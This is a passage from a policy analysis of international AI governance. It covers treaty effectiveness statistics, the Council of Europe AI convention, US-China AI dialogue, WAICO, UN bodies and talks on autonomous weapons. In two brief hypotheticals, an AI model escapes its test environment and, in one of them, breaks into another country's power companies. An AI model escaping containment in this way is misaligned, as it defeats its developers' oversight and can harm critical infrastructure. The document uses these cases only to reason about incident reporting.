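| Non-members | 10, of which 9 test | 40, of which 8 test | 17 of 50, or 34% |

Members are more than twice as likely as non-members to test, although the treaty has had no effect. A researcher who knew which states were cautious could compare cautious members with cautious non-members and would find no difference in testing, but a government's motives are hard to observe.

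The bias can also make a useful treaty look harmful. If 40 careless states and 10 cautious ones joined, and membership raised the share that test by 10 percentage points in each group, 44% of members would test, compared with 76% of non-members.

The political scientists Beth Simmons and Jana von Stein disagreed over how much of the compliance with an International Monetary Fund (IMF) rule is due to selection, meaning that the countries that accept the rule would have followed it anyway. Countries that accept Article VIII of the IMF's treaty promise not to restrict payments for imports and other current transactions. In yearly data on up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997, countries that had accepted it imposed restrictions in 350 of 1,354 observations (26%), compared with 1,326 of 1,746 (76%) for countries that had not. After adjusting for measurable differences between countries, Simmons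 estimated in 2000 that accepting Article VIII made restrictions up to 27% less likely.

But many countries had removed their restrictions before they signed, as von Stein showed in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005). The share with restrictions fell from 70% to 31% about four years before signature. After adjusting for other factors, von Stein could not distinguish countries in those last four years from countries that had already signed. The IMF encouraged governments to remove their restrictions before signing. When von Stein's model allowed for unmeasured motives, the legal obligation appeared to have little effect of its own.

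In *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, Simmons and Hopkins (2005) replied to von Stein that a treaty can both attract willing states and constrain them. They criticised von Stein's method for its strong statistical assumptions and argued that selection bias explained little of the difference between the two results.

The timing is good evidence that signing the treaty did not start the change, but it does not show that the treaty was irrelevant. The prospect of membership may have led some governments to lift their restrictions. An AI treaty that admitted only states with a working system of inspections could similarly have much of its effect before any state ratified it. A treaty commitment may also matter most years later, when a new government wants to break it.

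### Human rights treaties

In *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?*, Hathaway (2002) studied the records of 166 countries over nearly 40 years on genocide, torture, fair trials, civil liberties and the political representation of women. Countries that had ratified the relevant treaties generally had better ratings. But after adjusting for factors such as economic development, war and democracy, Hathaway found no treaty whose members reliably did better than expected, and several whose members seemed to do worse. Fully democratic countries were a partial exception, with some evidence of better practices after ratification.

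Abusive governments were much more willing to ratify the Convention against Torture than to accept its Article 21, an optional provision that lets other parties file complaints against a state. Among countries in the upper half of the democracy scale, the ratification rate for the convention was 49% at the best torture rating and 51% at the worst. For Article 21, the rate was 42% at the best rating and 2% at the worst.

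Hathaway's explanation is that ratifying a treaty earns a government credit and relieves pressure for costly changes, if nobody checks what it does next. *Human Rights in a Globalizing World* also argues that governments often ratify for show, but adds that the growing legitimacy of human rights helps civil society groups improve what states actually do. Hathaway acknowledges that the apparent harm might be misleading, because countries with worse practices may be more inclined to ratify or because outsiders may learn more about abuses in countries that ratify.

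Over the years, monitors have looked harder for abuse, looked in more places and classified more acts as abuse, according to The Journalist's Resource's summary of an argument by the political scientist Christopher Fariss. A police force that tortured as many people in 2005 as in 1985 could therefore get a worse human rights rating in 2005. More countries had ratified treaties by then, so ratification would appear to be associated with worsening abuse. After correcting for this change in monitoring, *The Changing Standard of Accountability* (Fariss, 2017) found that ratification was associated with more respect for human rights.

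The correction creates another problem. If ratifications and human rights scores both rise over several decades, they will be correlated even if neither affects the other. *Treaties and Human Rights* (2018) warns that researchers who ignore such trends may wrongly conclude that treaties improve human rights.

Fariss's work makes it hard to argue that these treaties cause abuse, but the size of any benefit is uncertain. Studies that find improvements mostly find them in countries that are democratic or becoming so. This is plausible because judges, journalists and voters there can hold their own government to its promise.

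### How often sanctions work

The best-known data on economic sanctions come from *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, a study by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott that first appeared in 1985. They gave each case two scores from 1 to 4, one for how far the target did what the sanctioning side wanted and one for how much the sanctions contributed. They multiplied the scores and counted 9 or more as a success, so a partial success could qualify. By this measure, sanctions succeeded in 40 of 115 cases between 1914 and 1990, or about a third. The third edition, with 174 case studies, again found a success rate of about a third. The rate was about half when the aim was a modest change of policy and about 30% for most larger aims.

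Pape (1997), in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, re-examined the 40 successes and accepted only five:

| Pape's verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| Direct or indirect use of force settled the matter | 18 |
| No evidence that the target made the demanded concessions | 8 |
| Not a case of economic sanctions | 6 |
| Impossible to determine | 3 |
| Success for sanctions | 5 |

Pape's reanalysis reduces the success rate of sanctions to about 4%. Elliott defended the original study by Hufbauer and his colleagues, but Pape maintained his position in *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work*. They disagreed partly because they were measuring different things. Pape wanted to know whether sanctions work without force and excluded trade disputes, while Hufbauer and his colleagues also credited sanctions that contributed alongside other pressure. Their figure is more relevant to an AI treaty whose members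 would combine trade penalties with diplomacy, though Pape's is a reason not to rely on the penalties alone.

Both counts largely omit threats that succeeded before anyone imposed sanctions. Suppose a government threatens sanctions 100 times. Forty targets give in immediately, and 15 of the other 60 give in after sanctions begin. A researcher who counts only imposed sanctions will report a success rate of 25%, although the policy worked in 55% of cases.

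Newer data sets, such as Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions, which covers 1,412 episodes from 1945 to 2005, include threats as well as imposed sanctions. In these data, both were more likely to succeed if they were costly for the target and an international institution was involved. In disputes over economic and regulatory matters, where threats are easier to observe, many targets gave way before sanctions began, and they made significantly larger concessions than targets that held out. After almost four decades of research, studies still disagree on whether close trade links or good earlier relations make sanctions more effective.

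Threats of sanctions look more effective than sanctions themselves partly because the governments most willing to give way do so early, leaving sanctions for the hardest cases. A penalty written into a treaty is a standing threat, so it may have most of its effect without being imposed. But if a state breaks the treaty despite knowing the penalty, imposing it will often fail to change that state's decision, as happened with Iran in 2025.

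### A treaty on values and a treaty on limits

An AI treaty built on European values would resemble human rights treaties, and Hathaway notes that states have little incentive to police each other's compliance with those. The statistics suggest that such a treaty would help most in democracies, where people already have other protections. Its drafters could make the complaints procedure optional, which would attract more members and reveal which governments were willing to face scrutiny. A compulsory procedure would probably keep some governments out, but those governments might have ratified the treaty only for show.

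Reciprocal limits on frontier models would partly resemble trade agreements, in which each side makes concessions in return for the other's. *Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance* describes this exchange as the basis of enforcement in the World Trade Organization. It adds that disarmament treaties need independent inspection because a single state can undermine everyone's security. Exporters usually notice an illegal tariff quickly and complain to their governments. Outsiders might not notice a secret AI project, so inspectors would have to detect and report violations, as exporters do in trade.

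The success of trade treaties is only partly encouraging for limits on AI, because treaties setting such limits would also be security treaties. The 2022 review found that security treaties had no measurable effect on average.

### Why past averages may mislead about AI

Statistical studies are poor at measuring how well treaties prevent rare disasters. Suppose a treaty cut the yearly risk of an AI catastrophe from 1% to 0.5%. The chance of avoiding one for 30 years would be 74% without the treaty and 86% with it. The most likely outcome in both cases is no catastrophe, so a researcher who looked only at catastrophes would probably conclude that the treaty had done nothing. Studies of some security treaties may have the same problem. Researchers can study intermediate results, such as the number of weapons destroyed or the size of training runs, but they then have to assume that these affect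 the danger.

Individual treaties can also differ greatly from the average. The review found no measurable effect for environmental treaties as a group, although the Montreal Protocol eliminated most of the chemicals it covers. After the UN talks on plastics failed in August 2025, Rak Kim and Peter Bridgewater argued that most environmental treaties had not been effective, according to Utrecht University's *Global environmental treaties are paralysed*. Negotiators can choose a design closer to the Montreal Protocol's than to a typical treaty's if the problem allows it.

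Many of the treaties in these studies have dozens of parties or more, while a treaty limiting frontier AI models might begin with two or three. Poirier said that agreements among fewer than about five countries seemed to have more impact, possibly because their members already thought alike, which would not be true of the United States and China.

The sanctions data resemble the AI case even less. They mostly describe large economies putting pressure on much smaller ones, so the success rate of one third can't be used to estimate Europe's chances against either leading AI power. The data are more relevant to a smaller state that hosts data centres and depends on foreign trade, especially if several large economies jointly threaten it with sanctions.

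## The Council of Europe convention on AI

Researchers cannot yet measure the effects of AI treaties because the only binding treaty specifically on AI has not entered into force. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, opened this convention for signature in September 2024. The convention is a useful test because European governments wrote their values into it and let some outsiders help draft it.

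### The states in the room

In 2020 a Council of Europe committee suggested a framework convention, which sets broad principles and leaves governments wide discretion over how to apply them. Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, gives the committee's three reasons: detailed rules might be premature, more states would agree to be bound, and rigid regulation might obstruct innovation.

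A new Committee on Artificial Intelligence negotiated the text from 2022 to March 2024. The Council of Europe's explanatory report (2024) lists eleven non-member states that took part alongside the members and the EU: the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia, Israel, the Holy See and five Latin American countries (Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay). The Council admitted all eleven as states "sharing the values and aims of the Council of Europe". China did not take part, and the Council expelled Russia in March 2022, as the talks were starting. The convention therefore tests whether Europe can agree with governments that accept human rights in principle but regulate companies differently, and provides little evidence about whether Europe could agree with China.

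### What negotiators gave up

The committee published a first draft in June 2022. The largest changes came in the July 2023 draft, and most of them remained in the final text.

| Subject | Drafts of 2022 and early 2023 | Final text of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Private companies | The same scope as for public bodies | Each state chooses how to address the risks |
| Talking to an AI system | A right to know that it is one | States "seek to ensure" that people are told, as appropriate |
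| Decisions made with AI | A right to human review | Enough information to contest the decision, and a way to complain |
| Records | A right of access | Information for authorised bodies and, where appropriate, for the people affected |

Most accounts attribute the removal of the treaty's direct coverage of companies to the United States. In June 2023 the news site Euractiv reported, in *EU's AI ambitions at risk as US pushes to water down*, that an "American-led push to exclude private companies" might make the treaty worthless. The next draft dropped the direct coverage. The dispute continued until January 2024, when the United States, Canada, Israel, Japan and the United Kingdom threatened not to sign a treaty that covered companies, according to Akin Gump's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024). The Loop's *What the Council of Europe’s new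 treaty tells us* notes that President Biden's 2023 order on AI covered only federal agencies and argues that the United States got the same approach into the treaty.

The evidence for this account consists mainly of press reports and timing. Stoyanova warns that the influence of any single state is hard to document because the Council keeps governments' negotiating positions secret, as its secretariat confirmed to Stoyanova in 2025. Campaign groups could not observe the negotiations either. Biometric Update's *NGOs critical of biometrics technology excluded from process* cited a report that the United States had proposed keeping them out of the drafting, although 68 representatives of civil society and industry remained observers of the wider committee.

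The account is convincing about companies, an issue over which several governments reportedly made the same threat. One of them, the United Kingdom, is a member of the Council of Europe, so the disagreement was partly within Europe.

The account is much less convincing on security. The exemption for national defence uses wording from the Council of Europe's founding statute. Digital Watch's *Convention on AI faces further dilution following deadlock in negotiations* linked the security exemptions to the European Commission's wish to align the treaty with the AI Act, which has similar ones. European governments would probably have insisted on these exemptions even if the United States had not taken part in the negotiations.

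Negotiators also restored some of the protections they had weakened. Digital Watch complained that they had removed human oversight and the promotion of trust in AI systems, and had exempted law enforcement. The final text requires oversight, promotes trust in AI outputs and has no general exemption for law enforcement. It mentions health and the environment but contains no duty to protect either.

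### Principles and remedies

The Council of Europe (2024) organised the convention around seven principles: human dignity and individual autonomy, transparency and oversight, accountability, equality, privacy, reliability, and safe innovation. For most of them, each party must "adopt or maintain" measures that put the principle into practice. The word "maintain" lets a government rely on laws it already has. According to the explanatory report, the measures can include non-binding guidance, and the convention creates no new human rights.

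The convention does not ban any specific use of AI. Each party must assess whether it needs a ban or moratorium on uses it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A government that saw nothing wrong with scoring citizens on their behaviour could make this assessment and ban nothing, though its other human rights obligations would still apply.

Under the convention, people whose rights an AI system has violated should have access to "accessible and effective remedies". Governments must ensure that people can get enough information to contest a decision and can complain to a competent authority. But states must provide remedies only as far as their existing international obligations require and their legal systems allow. Complaints go to national authorities, and the convention creates no international body to hear them.

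Stoyanova argues that general wording does not necessarily mean weak obligations, because the principles could help courts to interpret human rights law. The European Court of Human Rights often refers to other Council of Europe treaties. It could use this one to decide, for instance, whether a city's automated benefits system respects privacy. Its judgments bind the Council's member states but not the United States, Canada or Japan, so this route would make the convention stricter only in Europe.

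### The choice on private companies

Under Article 3, a party must apply the convention to AI used by public authorities and by companies acting on their behalf. For all other companies, it must "address risks and impacts" either by applying the convention's principles and obligations to them or by taking "other appropriate measures". It must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies, and can change it at any time.

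According to the explanatory report, a party may not need to pass new laws and can use voluntary measures. A government could therefore agree a code of conduct with its AI companies, as long as the code addressed the risks. Stoyanova finds the two options hard to tell apart because both let governments choose the means.

Only three signatories had made a declaration by October 2026, according to the Dutch Treaty Database:

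- Norway will apply the principles and obligations to private actors. Its declaration is a single sentence and names no law.
- The EU will apply them through the AI Act to private actors that market, supply or use AI systems in the EU. It made no promise about what European companies sell elsewhere.
- Ukraine will take other appropriate measures, which it did not specify. It also excluded territory under Russian occupation until it regains control there.

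The EU's declaration is the most informative because anyone can read the AI Act and check what companies must do. It also ties the EU's compliance with the convention to the Act's timetable, so if the convention entered into force in 2027, the Act's main duties for high-risk systems might not yet apply.

The United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan have not declared a choice, so nobody can yet tell how US ratification would affect the companies that build many of the most capable models. An American government could ratify the convention, choose voluntary measures and leave those companies' legal duties largely unchanged.

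### Security, defence and research

The convention does not cover national defence. A party also does not have to apply it to activities that protect its national security interests, whoever carries them out. Those activities must still be consistent with international law and respect democratic institutions.

Ordinary police work falls under the convention unless national security is at stake. Governments can easily abuse this exception because no outside body has the power to decide whether they are applying it honestly. A government that used facial recognition to identify peaceful protesters could call them a security threat, and the other parties to the convention could do little more than object.

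Research and development on systems not yet available for use is also exempt, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A company could therefore usually train a far more capable model before the convention applied, and governments that want to limit training runs will need a different treaty. Some of the dangers that worry frontier developers, such as a model escaping its test environment, arise during research and development.

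### What would happen to a party in breach

Suppose a party's welfare agency used an AI system that wrongly stopped people's benefits and gave them no way to contest the decision. Four things could follow:

1. The people affected could complain to a national authority or go to court, as far as national law allowed. The convention requires each party to have at least one independent oversight body with adequate powers and resources.
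2. The government would have to report on how it was carrying out the convention. The first report is due within two years of joining. The government writes it, and the convention provides for no inspectors to check it.
3. Other parties could raise the matter in the Conference of the Parties, where all parties have representatives. The conference could recommend how to interpret the convention, but its recommendations are not binding.
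4. Another party could start a formal dispute. The two governments would have to seek a settlement by negotiation or another peaceful means. Either could refuse to go to a court or to ask the conference for help.

If the government still refused to change the system, the convention would impose no penalty. The closest it comes is allowing the conference to restrict a state's participation after the Council of Europe has expelled that state for serious violations of human rights or the rule of law. Similar measures are possible against a non-member if the Council breaks off relations with it on such grounds. A breach of the convention itself does not trigger either measure.

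A party that disliked the criticism could withdraw by giving notice. The withdrawal would take effect three to four months later, whereas the Vienna Convention's default notice period is at least twelve months.

The convention thus relies mainly on oversight, complaints and transparency, which made no measurable difference in the 2022 review of treaties by Hoffman, Poirier and colleagues. It may still help in countries with independent courts and a free press, as other human rights treaties seem to, but there is little reason to expect it to restrain a government that controls the courts and the press.

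### Signatures without ratifications

The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them by member states of the Council of Europe. The European Parliament approved it by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The EU then ratified it on 15 May 2026 at a ministerial meeting in Moldova. On 23 October 2026 the treaty register showed 21 signatories and one ratification.

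The EU's ratification counts towards the five required but not towards the three that must come from Council member states, since the EU is not a member state. None of the EU's 27 countries has signed separately. Unless some of them do, the three will have to come from the Council's other 19 members, 15 of which have signed, including Norway, Switzerland, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. The convention enters into force on the first day of the month after three months have passed since the last required ratification. If that ratification came on 10 January 2027, the convention would enter into force on 1 May.

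Some web pages wrongly state that the convention has already entered into force. *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* (Werner, 2024) includes an August 2025 update announcing entry into force on 1 November 2025, after ratifications by the United Kingdom, France and Norway, among others. The register lists none of the three as having ratified, and France has not signed in its own name.

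China and Russia have not signed the convention, and under the present rules they cannot. Only Council members, the EU and the eleven non-member states that took part in the negotiations may sign. Any other state can join only after the convention is in force and the Council invites it, which requires the consent of every party, so a single party could keep China out.

Five of the eleven non-member states (Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay) have signed the convention, but none has ratified it. The United States looks unlikely to ratify it for now, because the current administration prefers voluntary commitments and a treaty normally needs the support of two thirds of the Senate.

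### Whether the concessions were worth it

Critics objected to the convention's terms before it was finished. Campaign groups and researchers asked negotiators in an open letter to cover companies and public bodies equally and to reject blanket exemptions for security and defence (ARTICLE 19, *EU AI convention must not contain rights carve-outs*). The Council's Parliamentary Assembly, made up of members of national parliaments, welcomed the finished draft but regretted that it "does not cover to an equal extent public and private actors" (CAIDP, *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty*). Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, sees the convention's flexible, technology-neutral principles as a strength but expects the exemptions to limit its effect.

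The results so far favour the critics. Europe weakened the duties on companies and gained five signatories from outside the continent, but none of these signatories has consented to be bound. The weaker wording also applies to European parties. Norway and the EU have still chosen the stricter option, but a future Norwegian government could switch to voluntary measures without leaving the convention.

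Insisting on a stricter convention would also have had drawbacks. Lamont (2024), in *The Council of Europe’s draft AI Treaty*, describes fears that the whole effort would collapse. Without the United States, Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom, a stricter convention would have been largely a treaty among countries that already had the AI Act or were likely to follow it. It would have protected people from companies in some places where the present text may not, such as the Council's members outside the EU, but it would not have brought in the main AI powers.

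Some critics preferred a weak convention to none. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an advocacy group, had protested against the secrecy of the talks and the exemption for national security. After the Council adopted the text, CAIDP's president, Merve Hickok, nevertheless called it a "historic moment in AI governance" and urged governments to join quickly, according to the group's *Council of Europe Adopts First International Treaty on AI Governance*.

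### Convention 108 as a precedent

Defenders of the convention can also argue that framework treaties begin with general principles and grow stricter later. The preamble provides for further instruments on specific issues. According to the explanatory report, governments are expected to make major changes through protocols, which are additional treaties attached to the convention. The report also states that governments that choose "other appropriate measures" for companies are expected to develop their approach over time.

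The Council of Europe's treaty on personal data, known as Convention 108, is one test of this argument. It opened for signature in January 1981 and entered into force in 1985, so two years without entry into force is not unusual. All 46 Council members have ratified it, as have nine other states: Argentina, Cabo Verde, Mauritius, Mexico, Morocco, Russia, Senegal, Tunisia and Uruguay.

Convention 108 grew stricter over time. A 2001 protocol added a duty to set up independent data protection authorities. A 2018 protocol would give people a right not to be subject to a significant decision made solely by a machine without having their views considered. Stoyanova notes that the AI convention has no comparable provision, although it is newer and deals specifically with AI.

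But this growth was slow. Uruguay became the first non-European party only in 2013, 32 years after the treaty opened for signature. The 2018 protocol needed 38 ratifications to take effect without the consent of every party, and it still had fewer in 2025. A similar pace would be of little use for AI, where a rule can become outdated within a year or two.

Convention 108 also gave countries outside Europe a practical reason to join. Its parties generally may not block the flow of personal data to one another on privacy grounds, and the EU considers membership when it decides whether data can move freely to a country. Joining the AI convention does not make it easier to enter the European market, so a government outside Europe gains mainly in reputation.

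Even with this incentive, the United States and China, the states that matter most for AI, never joined Convention 108. Russia ratified it in 2013, while still a Council member, and remained a party after its expulsion. Being a party did not stop Russian police from using facial recognition to find the lone protester on the Moscow metro. The precedent supports the claim that a framework treaty can spread and acquire stricter rules, but it gives little reason to expect that such a treaty will change how an unwilling government behaves.

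The Council's convention on cybercrime is a more encouraging precedent for American participation. It has 76 parties, including the United States, Canada and Japan, but not China or Russia. It obliges parties to help one another obtain electronic evidence, so each government benefits directly from the others' compliance. Under the present AI convention, parties need to exchange information only "as appropriate". A protocol could offer a benefit similar to the cybercrime convention's, for instance by requiring parties to warn one another promptly about serious AI incidents. The protocol would bind only the states that ratified it, and governments that have not yet ratified the convention itself may be slow to do so.

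## AI agreements and talks beyond the Council of Europe

The United States, China and Russia take part in talks about AI outside the Council of Europe. These talks have produced one treaty, which founds an international organisation in Shanghai, and many declarations and dialogues.

### The American-Chinese statement on nuclear weapons

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Each government published the commitment in its own account of the meeting. The presidents signed nothing, the commitment is not legally binding, and neither side can check the other's launch procedures.

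The United States and China probably gave up little by making the statement. American policy already required a human decision, and China had shown no interest in leaving the decision to a machine. The statement also covers only the last step, so a president might still have a few minutes to decide whether to trust an AI system's classification of a radar signal as an incoming missile. But each leader publicly ruled out something that the other might have suspected him of planning, and such unfounded suspicion helped keep the Soviet biological weapons programme going. Russia has not joined the statement.

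Two months earlier, China had declined to endorse a declaration with similar wording on nuclear weapons at a summit on military AI in Seoul. About 60 countries, including the United States, supported it. China's refusal did not mean that it rejected human control of nuclear weapons. It may have objected to other parts of the declaration or preferred to make the promise only to the United States.

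### The incident channel of September 2026

Xi made a state visit to Washington in September 2026. Xinhua's *Urgent: China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) announced that China and the United States would hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents. Their officials had already discussed AI a few days earlier, alongside trade consultations, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the two sides also planned a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces. None of these steps is a treaty, and Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) noted in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* that the summit ended without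 a formal AI agreement.

The two governments described the channel in similar terms but used different names for the technology. The White House said the leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Chinese announcement uses only "artificial intelligence". A hotline can work despite this difference, but the drafters of a treaty would have to agree on which systems the treaty covers.

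Neither government has explained publicly who will staff the channel or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The most specific agenda came from 玉渊谭天, a commentary account linked to Chinese state television, in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the US and China will discuss in the November AI dialogue"). Citing people involved in the Chinese negotiations, it proposed that the two sides first define a "major risk" and a serious loss of control. They would then decide which incidents to report, how quickly and with what information, and what to do if one side failed to report. The commentary also called for more countries to have a say. It is not an official position, but in it a Chinese state outlet called for consequences for failing to report, and American officials have not mentioned any.

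Each side would have reason to report some incidents through the channel and withhold others. Suppose an American model escaped from a test and began breaking into Chinese power companies. The US government would want to warn China at once, because China might otherwise mistake the intrusion for an American attack. If the same model had escaped but stayed inside its developer's own network, China might never learn of the incident unless the US reported it, and a report would reveal how capable the model was and how poorly the company had contained it. The channel is therefore most likely to carry news that the other side would soon discover anyway. That would still be useful in a crisis, but neither government would get a full picture of the other's accidents.

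A channel also fails if one side does not answer. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart. The 1986 treaty on nuclear accidents is formally stronger because it obliges its parties to report them.

### Two accounts of the Shenzhen meeting

Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described an agreement on military AI in a television interview, reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He worded it in two ways, saying that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes and that no "major military operation" should begin without human involvement.

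These versions would have very different effects. Many warships carry guns that can fire at incoming missiles without a person approving each shot. The first version might forbid that, while the second would not. "Involved" is also weak, since a commander who switches on a swarm of drones and walks away is still involved in what they do next. If the second version is the right one, both armed forces could probably comply without changing their plans.

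China's account does not contain either version. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi as saying that the two countries should guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it always remains under human control. It does not mention military AI or report any remark by Trump on AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) found that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. Bessent may have turned a general remark by Xi into a military commitment, or China may have agreed in private and preferred not to say so. Neither side has explained how the agreement would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

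The American side was not consistent about regulation either. Trump said he and Xi had agreed that guardrails for AI were good, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The same day, he warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). In September, Xi had also urged safeguards and Trump had resisted curbs, The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) reported.

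Before the meeting, Bessent said the dialogue would also cover methods of testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Discussing these methods would be a larger step than an alert channel, because a government that explains how it tests for dangerous abilities also reveals which abilities it worries about. Xinhua's account of Shenzhen mentions neither testing nor the dialogue.

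Three days before the presidents met, the US Commerce Department moved to tighten China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. Bessent insisted the understanding on military AI had "nothing to do with competition". China may not treat the two issues as separate, because its own safety framework lists foreign export controls among the risks to AI safety. In a serious negotiation, China would probably ask for access to chips in return for accepting limits.

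Russia's President Putin joined Trump and Xi in Shenzhen for a joint declaration. Croucher (2026), in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, summarised its contents as UN reform, fuel supplies, officials' immunity from international courts, and a repetition of the 1985 statement against nuclear war. That list does not include AI. Reuters reported that Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration.

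### WAICO and Pax Silica

China has put more effort into a new organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which Premier Li Qiang proposed in July 2025. A year later, 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The founding members include China, Russia, Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Indonesia and Laos. Eight more countries (Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam) signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026), so at least 37 countries have signed.

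WAICO's founding agreement is a treaty, unlike everything else that China and the United States have agreed on AI. According to Xinhua's summary, it sets up an independent intergovernmental body, with its headquarters in Shanghai, that should promote cooperation and global governance so that AI is "beneficial, safe and fair". The summary mentions no restrictions on what members may build, no inspections and no penalties. Treaties of this type usually oblige members to pay contributions and give the organisation's staff legal protection. If this one requires nothing more, a member could comply with it and still develop any AI system it liked.

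An organisation can take on stronger functions after it is founded. The International Atomic Energy Agency dates from 1957, but most states accepted inspections of all their nuclear material only after the Non-Proliferation Treaty required it. WAICO could develop the same way if its members wanted it to. According to Tanner and colleagues, Chinese officials present it as a platform for cooperation on innovation, which is probably what attracts most of the members. A government in Togo or Laos has more to gain from cheap models, training and computing power than from a limit on frontier models that it cannot build.

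European governments have a reason to monitor WAICO's work even if they don't join. If it began issuing safety tests, its members might adopt tests that treat political content as a safety matter, as China's own tests do. Companies selling in those countries would then have to choose which standard to build for.

The United States leads Pax Silica, a group that aims to secure the supply of chips, rare earths and other materials for AI. It began in December 2025 with a non-binding declaration. Ten partners, including the EU, Germany and the Netherlands, joined at a meeting in June 2026, bringing the total to 24. At the same meeting, 35 countries including the United States signed a statement in favour of AI-led growth. Pax Silica contains no safety limits, but it matters for treaties because its members control much of the equipment that any limit on computing power would depend on.

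China regards such groups as attempts to exclude it. Days before the Shenzhen meeting, a journalist asked the Chinese foreign ministry about a supply-chain agreement the United States had signed with nine countries. The spokesperson replied that nobody should draw ideological lines in AI or form closed, exclusive circles (曾, 2026, *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*).

### The United Nations panel and dialogue

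The UN has created two bodies on AI, and neither can impose obligations. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members from all five UN regions and a three-year mandate. Its chairs are the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa. In its first report, in July 2026, the panel described the state of the science but made no policy recommendations, which the chairs thought would politicise the panel's work.

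A body without powers might still be useful. A government has little reason to trust a rival's warnings about how bad an AI race would be, but it may find a panel with members from both sides and many other countries easier to believe. But the panel reports only once a year, while the length of software tasks AI agents can complete doubles every four to seven months, as the panel itself found. The panel also warned that policymakers who wait for clear evidence may get it too late to act.

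The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is the political counterpart of the panel. It first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with all 193 UN members as well as companies, researchers and campaign groups. Participants discussed opportunities, the gap between rich and poor countries, safety, and human rights. The United States sent a White House adviser, who emphasised adoption and economic growth. The EU's representative warned of a race to the bottom. The second meeting will be in New York in May 2027, and the General Assembly has not yet authorised any more.

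Participants in a later discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarised were moderately positive. More than one saw the Geneva meeting as the first real opportunity for governments in poorer countries to shape global AI rules. Others found it abstract. The United States has rejected the idea behind the meeting. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States opposed "centralized control and global governance" of AI. As long as that is American policy, the UN can host discussions about limits on AI but cannot make the United States, the leading AI power, accept any.

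### Talks on autonomous weapons

The UN talks closest to a treaty concern autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty on arms such as incendiary weapons and booby traps. The United States, China, Russia and India are parties to it. Since 2023 a group of government experts has had the task of drafting elements of a possible agreement, leaving open whether it should be binding. The drafts would ban autonomous weapons that cannot be used in accordance with the laws of war and set rules on human control for the rest.

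The experts were to report to a review conference of the convention's parties in November 2026. The parties decide by consensus, so Russia, the United States or any other party can block negotiations on a binding text. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a treaty by the end of 2026 and repeated his call for controls at the Geneva dialogue in July. But support among the military powers has shrunk. The United States voted for the General Assembly's first resolution on the subject in 2023, then joined Russia in voting against a new one in 2025.

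Supporters of a ban can also negotiate outside the convention, where no single government has a veto. Campaigners and willing governments did this for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster bombs in 2008, after talks under the convention had produced less than they wanted. Both efforts led to binding treaties with more than 100 parties, but China, Russia and the United States joined neither.

Members can leave a weapons treaty when a rival stays outside it. In 2025, three years after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland decided to leave the landmine treaty. All five are EU democracies that had accepted the treaty's humanitarian purpose, but they concluded that they might need mines against neighbouring Russia, which had never given them up. A European ban on autonomous weapons would face the same pressure if Russia continued to develop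 them.

Voluntary declarations on military AI have lost support too. The United States and China both endorsed the first, in The Hague in 2023, but China did not endorse the second, in Seoul. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed, and neither the United States nor China was among them. Governments withheld support even though none of these declarations provided for inspections or penalties.

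### From Bletchley to Manchester

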